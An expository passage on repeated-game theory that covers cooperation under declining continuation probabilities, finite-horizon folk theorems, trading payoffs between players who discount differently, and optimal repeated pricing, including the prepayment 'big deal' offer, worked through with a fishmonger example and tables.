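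Players who can choose from a continuous range of actions can make the temptation to break an agreement as small as they like. Suppose each player chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which lowers his own payoff by a² and raises the other's by 2a. Zero effort is the only equilibrium of a single round, but if both choose a, each gets 2a − a². The temptation is the a² a player gains by switching to zero effort. Halving a small effort roughly halves the value of the agreement but divides the temptation by four, so the players can sustain an agreement by lowering the effort it requires as future rounds count for less.

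If shirking ends the agreement for good, the highest effort that the players can sustain in round t satisfies

a_t² = 2δ_{t+1}a_{t+1},

provided the result is no more than 1. The left side is what a player saves by shirking today, and the right side is what he loses. From round t + 1 on, the agreement is worth 2a_{t+1} − a_{t+1}² plus the discounted value of all later rounds. By the same equation one round later, that last part equals a_{t+1}², so the total is 2a_{t+1}.

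Each step back towards round 1 takes another square root:

a_1 = 2 × δ_2^(1/2) × δ_3^(1/4) × δ_4^(1/8) × ...

A probability far in the future affects today's effort only through a tiny power of itself, but there are infinitely many of them. Taking logarithms shows that the product is positive exactly when the sum

Σ 2^(−t) ln δ_t

is finite. Bernheim and Dasgupta use this sum as their test, and Benoît and Krishna say that probabilities that pass it decline slowly. For smooth games whose single equilibrium leaves room for both players to gain, some cooperation is possible if the probabilities decline slowly, and none is possible otherwise.

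| Probability δ_t | Value for rounds 2, 3 and 4 | Sum | Highest effort in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | −0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10^(−t) | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 | −4.61 | 0.002 |
| exp(−2^t) | 0.018, 0.0003, 0.0000001 | −∞ | 0 |

A discount sequence can fall quickly and still pass the test. With δ_t = 1/t, the probability of reaching round t is 1/t!, where t! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to t, and the game lasts only 1.72 rounds on average. Yet the players can sustain efforts of 0.72, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.34 in the first four rounds, and some positive effort in every later one. Even δ_t = 10^(−t) passes. With δ_t = exp(−2^t), every term of the sum is −1, so each further round of the tail divides the highest possible first-round effort by about 7.4, which drives it to zero. This sequence makes a second round more likely than 10^(−t) does, but it fails the test because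 its later probabilities fall too fast.

Arribas and Urbano (2000), in *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, find a similar split by starting from the probability that the game ends in each round. For a broad class of prisoner's dilemmas with finitely many actions, they show that the limit of the ratio P(N = t + 1)/P(N = t) determines whether cooperation is possible. Under a constant hazard, this ratio equals γ in every round. If the ratio tends to zero, as it does for δ_t = 1/t, cooperation is impossible with finitely many actions but may still be possible in games with smooth payoffs.

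### Finite games with something left to lose

Unravelling from a known last round requires that round to have only one equilibrium. If the one-round game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, the players can choose between them based on earlier behaviour.

*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) gives an example with one equilibrium that pays each player 2 and another that pays each 1. A third combination of actions would pay each player 3, but it is not an equilibrium. In a game of T rounds, the players can still use it in all but the last two rounds, then play the equilibrium that pays 2. If anyone deviates, all players spend the rest of the game playing the equilibrium that pays 1. Each player earns 3T − 2, or 28 over ten rounds. If they instead used every round to play the equilibrium that pays 2, each would earn 20.

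Benoit and Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) turned this idea into a folk theorem for long finite games. The proof requires every player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game, so that the others can threaten him near the end.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, shows that threats can also work in a chain. In his example with three players, only player 3 has two equilibrium payoffs at first. The threat of the worse one can make player 3 act against his immediate interest for a while. This changes what player 2 can get in those rounds, which creates a threat against player 2. Together, the threats against players 2 and 3 make it possible to threaten player 1. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and player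 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

Smith proves that if a chain of this kind reaches every player, patient players in a long enough game can approximate any outcome that the folk theorem allows. (His theorem also covers games in which some players have equivalent interests, where the range of outcomes can be smaller.) If no such chain reaches a particular player, that player gets his one-round equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

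Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat every repeated game as a finite game followed by an end-game, which may be finite or endless. The end-game carries a threat of size M if it has one equilibrium that serves as a reward and, for each player, another that gives him at least M less. They prove that a fixed M is enough for a folk theorem, however long the first part lasts. The threat only has to keep cooperation from unravelling just before the end-game, because in earlier rounds the players still have plenty of future cooperation to lose.

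They use the prisoner's dilemma at x = 5 to show how small the threat can be. At the start, each player pays enough into a joint account for the payment to grow to 4 by the end of the game. After the last round, both announce how to divide the 8, and they receive nothing unless their announcements match. They take 4 each if both have cooperated, but if one has defected, the other gets all 8. Defecting in the last round gains 3 and loses 4, so both players cooperate to the end. The final balance can be 8 however many rounds the game lasts.

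When players can choose from a continuous range of actions, and the one-round equilibrium leaves room for both to gain, any positive amount to divide at the end is enough. Benoît and Krishna suggest that two competing firms would need only a penny, if they are patient and the game is long enough. They also wonder whether the gold watch some companies give retiring employees serves this purpose.

Other known escapes from unravelling fit the same description. Players may ignore small gains, or suspect that the other player is slightly irrational, and either can create a threat near the end where none existed before. In an endless game with γ = 0.75, the remaining rounds provide the threat themselves, because permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria. In the endless game with δ_t = 1/2 + g^t/2 and x = 5, the tail has only one equilibrium and therefore carries no threat.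 (The approach does not cover long-run averages, where the end-game would be all that counts.)

### A price that depends on the tail

The fishmonger faces the same problem if he can't commit to future prices, even when everyone knows that the buyer's value is 0.8. If the last day is known, backward induction gives a price of 0.8 every day. In an endless game, he and the buyer can settle on 0.5. The buyer refuses any higher price, and the fishmonger returns to 0.5 the next day. If the buyer ever gives in, the fishmonger charges 0.8 from then on and the buyer pays it.

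Suppose the seller tries a price just above 0.5. Giving in brings the buyer almost 0.3 today and nothing afterwards. Refusing brings him nothing today but 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 0.3(Γ_t − 1). He is therefore willing to hold out whenever

Γ_t ≥ 2.

If this is true in every round, the seller gains nothing by asking for more than 0.5. The 0.3 cancels out of the condition, so the same tail would support any other price between 0 and 0.8.

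A horizon of 1,000 days fails the test on the last day, and the price is 0.8 from the start. Geometric weights with γ = 0.5 just pass, although they sum to only 2. Benoît and Krishna's sequence, which rules out all cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at x = 5, also passes in every round. The test uses the buyer's weights and does not depend on the seller's patience.

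## What it means for two players to discount differently

In most of the results so far, both players have the same weights. But a fishmonger who owes rent tonight probably discounts next week's revenue more heavily than a customer with savings discounts next week's fish. When the weights differ, both players can gain by rearranging payoffs over time. The direction depends on who is more patient, which can be hard to tell with general discount sequences.

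### Two ways to be more patient

Under geometric discounting, the player with the larger γ is more patient. Other sequences may cross, so that each player puts more weight than the other on some rounds. Vanunts and Drutsa therefore use two definitions. The seller is more patient overall if his weight is at least as large as the buyer's in every round, with both first weights set to 1. He is more patient round by round if his discount ratio is at least as large in every round. The second condition implies the first, because each weight is the product of the discount ratios before it. The converse fails, as this example shows:

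| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Buyer's weight | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Seller's discount ratio | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Buyer's discount ratio | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Seller's weight divided by buyer's | 1 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 2 |

The seller is more patient overall, but the buyer has the higher discount ratio between rounds 2 and 3. The seller is more patient round by round exactly when the quotient in the last row never falls.

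If the weights are survival probabilities, a player who is more patient overall thinks the game more likely to reach each round. The seller in the table expects 2.8 rounds and the buyer 2.25. A player who is more patient round by round expects a smaller hazard after every round, where the hazard is the probability that the game ends then, given that it has got that far. The seller's hazard after round 2 is 0.444 and the buyer's is 0.25. Once they are in round 2, the seller is therefore less confident than the buyer that they will reach round 3, although he was more confident before play.

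A player who starts out more patient overall can therefore stop being so as the game goes on. Measured from round 2, the seller's remaining weights are 1, 0.556, 0.444 and the buyer's are 1, 0.75, 0.333, so neither is now more patient overall. A player who is more patient round by round remains more patient overall, because being more patient round by round is equivalent to being more patient overall in the remaining game from every starting round.

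Some pairs of discount sequences cannot be ordered even at the start. The weights for a four-round horizon and geometric weights with γ = 0.75 both sum to 4, but the four-round horizon puts more weight on rounds 2 to 4, while the geometric sequence puts more on every later round.

### Where the difference can come from

A shared risk that the game will end cannot make the players' weights differ. Suppose they agree on the survival probabilities, and let β_S and β_B be the seller's and the buyer's time preference. Each weight is a survival probability multiplied by a power of β, so the quotient of the two weights is

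β_S^(t−1) P(N ≥ t) / (β_B^(t−1) P(N ≥ t)) = (β_S/β_B)^(t−1).

If neither player minds waiting, their weights are the same however likely the game is to end, because that probability affects both equally. Vanunts and Drutsa make a similar point about inflation, which reduces the value of later money for both sides equally.

A shared risk that the game will end makes the difference between the players' discount factors less important. With β_S = 0.95 and β_B = 0.8, the total weights in an endless game are 20 and 5. If the game also has a 25% chance of ending after each round, the totals fall to 3.48 and 2.5. The ratio of the players' weights in any given round is unchanged, but the later rounds, where the players differ most, count for little.

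Two players may weight future payments differently because their time preferences differ, which may simply reflect what each pays to borrow. A player who borrows at 25% interest per round values a payment next round at 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the same payment today, while one who pays 100% values it at 0.5. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, mention that players may face different interest rates because lenders trust some of them more than others. Time preference may also vary with how much a player consumes, and Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, find that this can create differences between players.

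Payoffs may also continue for one side only. Suppose a sales agent bargains on behalf of a firm and earns a commission on each sale. If he changes jobs, the firm and the buyer go on trading but his commission stops. His weight on each round is the firm's weight multiplied by the probability that he still works there in that round.

Finally, the players may disagree about how long the game will last. If the buyer thinks the fishmonger returns each morning with probability 0.5 and the fishmonger puts it at 0.9, they weight future payoffs as an impatient buyer and a patient seller would.

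### Trading payoffs across time

Suppose both players know that a fish is worth 0.8 to the buyer, or 4 coins worth 0.2 each. At a price of 1 coin, the buyer gets a surplus of 3 coins and the seller gets 1. At a price of 3, these payoffs are reversed. The buyer's discount factor is 0.5 and the seller's is 0.9. We can compare plans by each player's average payoff per round, which is his discounted total divided by the sum of his discount weights.

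A price of 2 every day gives each player an average of 2. If their weights were equal, no other sequence of prices could raise one average without lowering the other, because the players share 4 coins a day. But suppose instead that the price is 1 for the first two days and 3 ever after. Those two days carry 75% of the buyer's total weight and only 19% of the seller's, so the averages are

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 for the buyer, and

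0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.62 for the seller.

Both are better off than at a steady price of 2, and the averages add up to 5.12, although there are never more than 4 coins to share in a day.

| Days at the low price | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.62 | 5.12 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.46 | 5.21 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 2.31 | 5.19 |

The plan works like a loan from the seller to the buyer. For one extra coin on day one, the buyer would give up as many as 1/0.25 = 4 coins on day three, and the seller would accept as few as 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. Any repayment between these amounts benefits both. In general, the buyer should borrow in one round and repay in a later one if the ratio of the seller's weight to the buyer's is higher in the later round. If the seller is more patient from each round to the next, he never borrows. In the four-round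 table above, however, the ratio drops from round 2 to round 3, so the seller should borrow from the buyer in round 2 and repay in round 3, even though he is more patient overall.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players with different discount factors can typically reach average payoffs beyond those available in a single round. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, describes efficient play as starting with the actions that impatient players prefer and later switching to those that patient players prefer.

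The gains remain even when both players become very patient, as long as their relative patience stays the same. With discount factors of about 0.933 and 0.9895 (the tenth roots of 0.5 and 0.9), a low price for 20 days gives the same averages of 2.5 and 2.62.

Even players with the same discount factor can trade in this way if they are at different stages of their careers. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, study games in which players retire at different times and successors replace them. In a workshop with two partners, for example, everyone might spend the first half of a career with an older partner and the second half with a younger one. In each round, one partner gets 3 and the other gets 1. If the younger one always gets 3, and payoffs half a career later count half as much, everyone who works a full career averages (3 + 0.5)/1.5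 = 2.33, compared with 2 if the partners split the payoffs equally. The older founding partner loses out, because he never has a turn as the younger one. Kim and Morooka prove that the range of possible averages shrinks as the common discount factor rises.

Players with different discount factors can disagree about the best plan even when they receive identical payoffs. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* by Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million and a year's income, and then earn $6 million each per year. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, wants to expand immediately, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, never wants to expand. Waiting two years and then expanding gives the highest sum of their discounted totals.

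Adding their totals is like giving the pair a single discount sequence, the average of the two geometric ones: 1, 0.5, 0.278, 0.167 and so on. As with the buyer who didn't know whether his fishmonger was reliable, the discount ratio rises over time, here from 0.5 towards 2/3. If Alice and Bob restarted these weights every year, they would always decide to wait another two years, and so never expand.

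### When the trade is only a bet

The two-day discount benefits both players if their weights reflect interest rates. If the weights come only from disagreement about the fishmonger's return, every coin counts equally whenever it arrives, and the discount only moves coins from one player to the other. Compared with a steady price of 2, the buyer is 2 coins ahead after two days, level after four and 1 behind after five, so he gains if the fishmonger leaves within three days and loses if the fishmonger stays for five or more.

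If the true probability of another day is c, the buyer's expected gain from the plan is

(1 − 2c²)/(1 − c),

and the seller's expected gain is the same number with the opposite sign. If the buyer is right and c = 0.5, he gains 1 coin on average at the seller's expense. If the seller is right and c = 0.9, the buyer loses 6.2.

The bet is harder to explain if the disagreement comes from private information. Suppose both players initially think the fishmonger is equally likely to stay for two days or five, and then the fishmonger alone learns which it is. The buyer still expects to gain half a coin from the plan, because he thinks he is equally likely to win 2 coins or lose 1. But the fishmonger will agree to it only if he is staying for five days, in which case the buyer loses, so the buyer should refuse any such plan that the fishmonger accepts.

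Milgrom and Stokey proved a general version of this in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If traders start with the same beliefs and have no other gains left from trade, new private information cannot give them all a reason to trade when everyone knows that everyone is willing. The result does not apply if the buyer and the fishmonger started with different beliefs, or if their interest rates also differ, so they may still agree on a price that rises over time.

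### Do people make these trades?

In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (2023), Agranov, Kim and Yariv tested this with 204 participants at Princeton. In each round, two players could coordinate on an outcome that paid one of them 6 points and the other 1, or on the reverse. If they failed, both got nothing. The experimenters created different discount factors by ending each player's participation separately. After each round, a player with a discount factor of 30% had a 30% chance that later rounds would still count for her, whether or not they counted for her partner.

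Subjects played in blocks of twelve rounds, with endings hidden as in Fréchette and Yuksel's block version. They knew each other's probabilities and could chat before each game. Everyone played ten games, with partners reassigned at random. The table covers the first twelve rounds of the last five games. "Took turns" means the players alternated the better payoff throughout, and "traded" means one player had it for the first few rounds and the other had it from then on.

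| Discount factors | Participants | Took turns | Traded | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

With discount factors of 90% and 30%, the sum of the players' discounted average payoffs is highest if the impatient player gets the better payoff for the first two rounds and the patient player gets it afterwards. Pairs who traded chose two rounds 29% of the time and three rounds 70% of the time. The third round lowers the sum only slightly, from 10.6 to 10.51. Taking turns would give only 8.21, even with the impatient player going first.

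When the discount factors are 40% and 30%, players have much less to gain from trading. The best trade gives a sum of 7.5, compared with 7.27 for taking turns, and the impatient player does better by taking turns if she goes first. This may be why trading was less common with these discount factors. The small difference in discount factors still helped players decide who should go first. When both had a discount factor of 30%, each badly wanted the first round, and 10% of conversations ended without an agreement. At 40% and 30%, over 99% of conversations ended in agreement, and 85% of the agreements to take turns gave the first round to the more impatient player.

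The gains in this experiment were real even though they came from random endings, because points awarded to a player whose participation had ended were lost. The players' task was easy in one respect, because once they expected to coordinate on a particular outcome, neither could gain by choosing anything else. The patient player could therefore rely on getting her later reward without threatening anyone. The results show that people recognise a profitable trade across time and can agree on it, but not that they could enforce one that a player was tempted to break.

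### Trades that one player would abandon

In the fishmonger's game, a player might well want to break the agreement. Suppose the buyer gets free fish for two days and then pays 5 coins a day for ever, which is 1 more than a fish is worth to him. His average is

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.75,

and the seller's is 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Both do better than with prices of 1 and then 3. But on day three the buyer faces a loss of 1 coin every day from then on, and he can avoid it by refusing to buy. Making him more patient would not help, because he would lose on every remaining day.

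Lehrer and Pauzner also show that many plans are not part of any equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though they give both players more over the whole game than they could secure alone. The less patient player takes his benefits early, and what remains for him later may be worth less than what he could get on his own. An equilibrium plan must give each player at least his secure payoff from every round onwards, a condition that Sugaya calls sequential individual rationality. For two players who see each other's moves, Lehrer and Pauzner show that the payoffs of every plan that meets this condition are equilibrium payoffs in the limit as both players become very patient with their relative patience fixed.

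The plan with prices of 1 and then 3 meets this condition, because the buyer still gains 1 coin a day after the price goes up. The players can enforce the plan with the threats from the previous section, except that if the seller asks for more than the agreed price, the buyer refuses and pays nothing for fish from then on. The buyer's total weight of 2 is just enough to make his refusal credible.

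Dasgupta and Ghosh work out how far such plans can go in an uneven prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 defects | 4, 2 | 9, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 7 | 5, 5 |

By defecting, player 1 can secure an average payoff of 4 and player 2 can secure 2. With a binding contract and suitable discount factors, the players could achieve any average payoffs between 0 and 9 for player 1 and between 0 and 7 for player 2, such as 8.9 and 6.9. But no equilibrium gives both more than 7.4 to player 1 and more than 5.4 to player 2.

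To see why, suppose player 2 is more patient and we recalculate both players' averages using her discount factor. Player 1's payoff from every round onwards is at least 4, and Dasgupta and Ghosh show that his average therefore remains at least 4 under the higher discount factor. Because both averages now use the same discount factor, the players could also reach them by mixing the four outcomes in the table. A mixture that gives player 1 at least 4 can give player 2 at most 5.4. The recalculation doesn't change player 2's average, so her original average is at most 5.4. If player 1 is more patient, the same argument shows that his average is at most 7.4.

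By the same reasoning, a patient fishmonger can average at most 4 coins, the full value of the fish, so the plan to give him an average of 4.05 could not have worked.

### Unlimited gains from lending money

If the players can also make binding loans, they don't need fish to gain from their different discount factors. Correa, Cristi and Vargas Koch (2024), in *The Simplicity of Optimal Dynamic Mechanisms*, give an example in which a buyer pays a seller now and gets a larger sum back in the next round. Suppose the buyer has a discount factor of 0.8 and the seller 0.5. If the buyer pays 1 now, he needs at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 back, and the seller is willing to repay up to 1/0.5 = 2. Halfway between these is 1.625, which gives

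−1 + 0.8 × 1.625 = 0.3 to the buyer, and

1 − 0.5 × 1.625 = 0.1875 to the seller.

A payment of 1,000 gives the two players 300 and 187.5, and the model doesn't limit the size of the loan. In reality, the seller would need cash less urgently after borrowing a large sum, so his discount factor would rise. Constant discount factors are plausible only for payments that are small compared with what a player owns or can borrow.

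A model of pricing therefore has to restrict payments, or the best plan will be an infinite loan. Correa and colleagues require that prices are never negative and that a buyer pays exactly when he receives the good. The fishmonger's game has only the first restriction. The seller can't repay the buyer in money, but he can charge a high price today and give the buyer free fish later. A patient buyer can therefore lend to the seller, though the buyer will never pay more than all the fish is worth to him. If the seller is more patient, he can lend by selling cheaply at first and charging more later, but the buyer is free to stop buying when the price goes up.

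## Committed prices when the seller is as patient as the buyer, or less

Vanunts and Drutsa prove that when the seller commits to his pricing rule and both players have the same weights, no rule earns him more in expectation than charging the best single price in every round. In the running example, that price earns him Γ/4 in expectation. In the two-day game at the start, for instance, a seller who cut his price after a refusal often earned less than one who charged 1/2 on both days.

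### Why changing the price doesn't help

Once the seller has announced his rule, the buyer chooses a plan, meaning a sequence of answers. Each plan gives him a discounted quantity of fish, q = Σ γ_t a_t, at a discounted cost of r = Σ γ_t a_t p_t. His surplus is

qv − r.

For any one plan, q and r are fixed, so the graph of his surplus against his value v is a straight line with slope q. Take the earlier two-day rule, which cuts the price from 1/2 to 1/4 after a refusal. If both players count the two days equally, the buyer has four plans:

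| Plan | Quantity q | Cost r | Surplus | Values for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both days | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 1/4 |
| Refuse, then buy at 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | v − 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Buy at 1/2, then refuse | 1 | 1/2 | v − 1/2 | None |
| Buy at 1/2 both days | 2 | 1 | 2v − 1 | Above 3/4 |

The buyer picks whichever line is highest at his value, so his best surplus follows the upper edge of the lines. As v rises, this edge can only switch to steeper lines, because once a steeper line crosses a flatter one, it stays above it. Buyers with higher values therefore never buy a smaller discounted quantity than buyers with lower values. The slope is always between 0 and Γ, the discounted quantity from buying in every round.

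Suppose the best plan switches at value x from quantity q and cost r to quantity q′ and cost r′. The two lines cross there, so q′x − r′ = qx − r, which gives

r′ − r = x(q′ − q).

The buyer pays exactly x for each extra unit. Because the players have the same weights, his discounted cost is also the seller's discounted revenue. The seller therefore earns x(q′ − q) more from every buyer whose value is above x, just as if he had offered the extra quantity at a single price of x. A fraction 1 − x of buyers have such values, so the switch adds

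(q′ − q) × x(1 − x)

to his expected revenue. The second factor is R(x), the expected revenue from one fish at a price of x.

A buyer with a value of 0 pays nothing, so these additions make up all of the seller's revenue. The extra quantities sum to at most Γ, so expected revenue is an average of the single-price revenues R(x), multiplied by at most Γ. Since R(x) is never more than 1/4, expected revenue cannot exceed Γ/4.

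In the two-day example, the switches at 1/4 and 3/4 each add one fish. R(1/4) and R(3/4) are both 3/16, so the seller expects 3/8, or 0.375, as in the first section. In effect, he prices one fish too low and the other too high.

In an endless game the buyer may have infinitely many plans, so the upper edge can bend smoothly instead of switching at separate points. Vanunts and Drutsa then replace the sum with an integral, and the bound stays the same. The proof requires a finite total weight, but the weights don't have to fall or follow any pattern. For the four sequences compared earlier, the most the seller can expect is 1 for the fixed horizon, 1 for endless geometric discounting, 0.68 for the geometric sequence that stops after four rounds and 0.6 for the irregular one. The theorem also holds for any continuous distribution of values with a finite average if 1/4 is replaced by the revenue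 from that distribution's best single price.

Devanur and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a shorter argument, which they trace to a 1984 paper by Baron and Besanko. If a seller could beat the best single price over many rounds, he could also beat it in a single sale. Suppose some rule earned more than Γ/4. A seller with one fish could let the buyer choose any plan from that rule, hand over the fish with probability q/Γ and charge r/Γ. Dividing both q and r by Γ wouldn't change the buyer's choice, so the seller would expect more than 1/4 from one fish. Myerson's work on auctions rules this out, even for sellers who use lotteries. Random prices therefore don't help in the repeated game either. Vanunts and Drutsa (2019) call the result "folklore wisdom" and credit it to Devanur and colleagues.

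### The prepayment offer

A constant price of 1/2 earns Γ/4, and the seller can earn the same amount by collecting everything in the first round, because the buyer cares about a plan's total discounted cost, not about when he pays it. Under this prepayment offer, which Vanunts and Drutsa call the "big deal", the first fish costs Γ/2, and a buyer who accepts gets all later fish free.

With γ = 0.8, Γ is 5 and the first price is 2.5. Accepting is worth

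5v − 2.5 = 5(v − 0.5),

which is exactly what the buyer would get by paying 0.5 every day. Buyers with values above 1/2 accept, and the seller expects 2.5 × 1/2 = 1.25, or Γ/4. Nobody would pay 2.5 for a single fish, since no fish is worth more than 1 to any buyer. A buyer who accepts is really paying for all the later fish too.

The offer also needs a price for buyers who refuse it. If p_1 is the first price, Vanunts and Drutsa's 2018 paper sets all later prices for these buyers at 2p_1/(Γ − 1), which is 1.25 here. No buyer in the running example would pay that much, so a refusal ends trade. The formula also works when values have no upper limit, because refusing and then buying every day is worth (Γ − 1)v − 2p_1, which is always less than the Γv − p_1 from accepting.

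The 2019 version has a gentler alternative, in which the price after a refusal is the best single price, 0.5. A buyer who waits then gets at most 4(v − 0.5), while accepting gives him 5(v − 0.5), so waiting is worse for everyone with a value above 0.5. Any lower price after a refusal would reduce the seller's revenue. At 0.4, for example, buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.9 would wait. The seller would then sell four discounted units at an effective price of 0.4 and one at 0.9, for an expected revenue of 4 × 0.24 + 0.09 = 1.05.

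Sellers can also choose a price schedule in between. A price of 1.5 on the first day and 0.25 on every later day, like a joining fee with cheap fish for members, costs the buyer 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5 in total. With equal weights, this schedule also earns the seller 1.25.

### A less patient seller

Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.5 while the buyer's is still 0.8. The buyer accepts the same offers as before, but the seller now cares a lot about when the money arrives.

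| Prices for a buyer who accepts | Expected revenue, seller's factor 0.8 | Expected revenue, seller's factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 on day one, then 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| 2.5 on day one, then free | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Vanunts and Drutsa prove that the prepayment offer is the best of all pricing rules whenever the seller's weight is no larger than the buyer's in any round. If the seller had the buyer's weights, the buyer would respond to any given rule in the same way, because he looks only at his own weights. The seller's revenue could not fall, because the same payments would count at least as heavily and prices are never negative. But with equal weights the seller can expect at most Γ_B/4, where Γ_B is the buyer's total weight, so his actual expected revenue cannot exceed that either. The prepayment offer reaches this limit because all the money arrives in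 round 1, when both players have a weight of 1.

A constant price of 1/2 earns Γ_S/4, where Γ_S is the seller's total weight. The prepayment offer therefore beats it by a factor of Γ_B/Γ_S, which for geometric discounting is

(1 − γ_S)/(1 − γ_B).

Here this ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The advantage grows without limit as the buyer's discount factor approaches 1. At 0.99, the first price is 50 and the seller expects to earn 25, fifty times as much as from the constant price.

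An impatient seller can earn as much as a patient one, which Vanunts and Drutsa find surprising. He sells everything on the first day, so his own weights on later days don't matter. His revenue depends on how highly the buyer values later fish today. Even a seller who cared only about the first day would expect 1.25, compared with 0.25 from charging 1/2 each day. The buyer pays upfront what he would otherwise have paid day by day, which is in effect a loan to the seller. The buyer gets 5(v − 0.5) under either rule, so the seller keeps the whole gain from this loan.

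### When the buyer is paying for a game that may end

A buyer who prepays 2.5 knows how many fish he will get if he discounts because he is impatient, but not if his weights are survival probabilities. In that case, a constant price leaves him better off however many days the game lasts, whereas prepaying leaves him worse off unless the fishmonger stays long enough for the fish to be worth 2.5. The table assumes that the game continues with probability 0.8 after each day.

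| Buyer's value | Average gain from either rule | Days needed to gain after prepaying | Probability of a loss after prepaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.36 |

A buyer with a value of 0.6 loses whenever the game lasts four days or fewer, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. With probability 0.2 the fishmonger leaves after the first day, and the buyer has paid 2.5 for one fish worth 0.6. His average gain is still 0.5, because the game occasionally lasts a long time.

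The theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumption that players are risk-neutral. Suppose instead that a total surplus of x gives the buyer satisfaction 1 − e^(−x), so that a loss of 1 hurts him about 2.7 times as much as a gain of 1 pleases him. Then even a buyer with a value of 1 refuses to prepay 2.5. If the seller turns away everyone who refuses, his best prepayment offer is about 1.26, which earns him about 0.74 on average. A constant price of 1/2 still earns a patient seller 1.25, because buyers who pay as they go never risk a loss. So the two rules are equally good for him only if the buyer doesn't mind risk. A seller with a discount factor of 0.5 would still prefer prepayment, since the constant price earns him only 0.5.

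Like the two-day discount in the last section, prepayment creates a real gain if the players' weights reflect interest rates, but it is only a bet if they disagree about how long the game will last. Vanunts and Drutsa also apply their result to a buyer who overestimates the chance of another round. Suppose neither player minds waiting, and the buyer puts this chance at 0.8 when it is really 0.5. The game then lasts two days on average, so a buyer with a value of 0.6 pays 2.5 for fish worth 1.2 on average. Even a buyer with a value of 1 loses on average. If the chance really is 0.8, a constant price would also have earned the seller 1.25 on average, so all he gains from prepayment is income that doesn't depend on how long the game lasts.

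The paper's example is an advertising platform that has more data than the advertiser about how long it will be able to reach a web user. The platform gains most from a prepayment offer when it expects the user to leave soon, so the advertiser should be as wary of such an offer as the buyer was when only the fishmonger knew his last day.

### What the seller has to know and promise

To set the first price, the seller needs to know how patient the buyer is, and a seller who overestimates that patience might earn nothing. A referee for NeurIPS (2019), which published the second paper, objected that the offer relies heavily on this knowledge, but thought the danger was in underestimating the buyer's patience. The next table shows what happens when the buyer's true discount factor is 0.8, the seller prices the offer for a different factor, and a buyer who refuses cannot buy later.

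| Seller's guess of the buyer's factor | First price | Lowest value that accepts | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.85 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A seller who underestimates the buyer's factor charges too little, but more buyers accept. Vanunts and Drutsa therefore suggest that a seller who knows only a lower limit on that factor should base the price on the limit. As long as the limit is above his own factor, he expects to earn more than he would from the constant price, whatever the buyer's true factor is. With a limit of 0.6 and his own factor of 0.5, he expects at least 0.625, compared with 0.5 from the constant price.

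Another referee doubted that a once-for-all deal matches real markets and suspected that the gap arises because sellers don't know how patient buyers are. Buyers may also lack the cash. A buyer who values each day's fish at 0.6 has to pay more than four times that amount on the first morning. If he can pay at most 1.5 on any day, the seller can charge 1.5 on day one and 1.25 on day two, then give him free fish. The buyer's discounted total is still 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2.5. A seller with a discount factor of 0.5 expects to earn 1.06 from this schedule, so he keeps most of the advantage of early payment.

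The buyer must also trust the seller to deliver. In the model a fish costs nothing, so the seller loses nothing by keeping his word. If each fish cost him even a little, he would save money by disappearing on day two. An impatient seller gains most from prepayment but also cares least about losing future business, so buyers have good reason to doubt him. Vanunts and Drutsa argue that advertising platforms can make credible promises because they run hundreds of millions of auctions a day, and advertisers would easily notice a broken promise.

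The seller's threat not to cut the price must also be credible. If the buyer expected a price of 0.25 after a refusal, waiting would be worth 4(v − 0.25) to him. This exceeds 5v − 2.5 whenever v is below 1.5, so nobody would accept the offer.

### Up-front fees when the value changes

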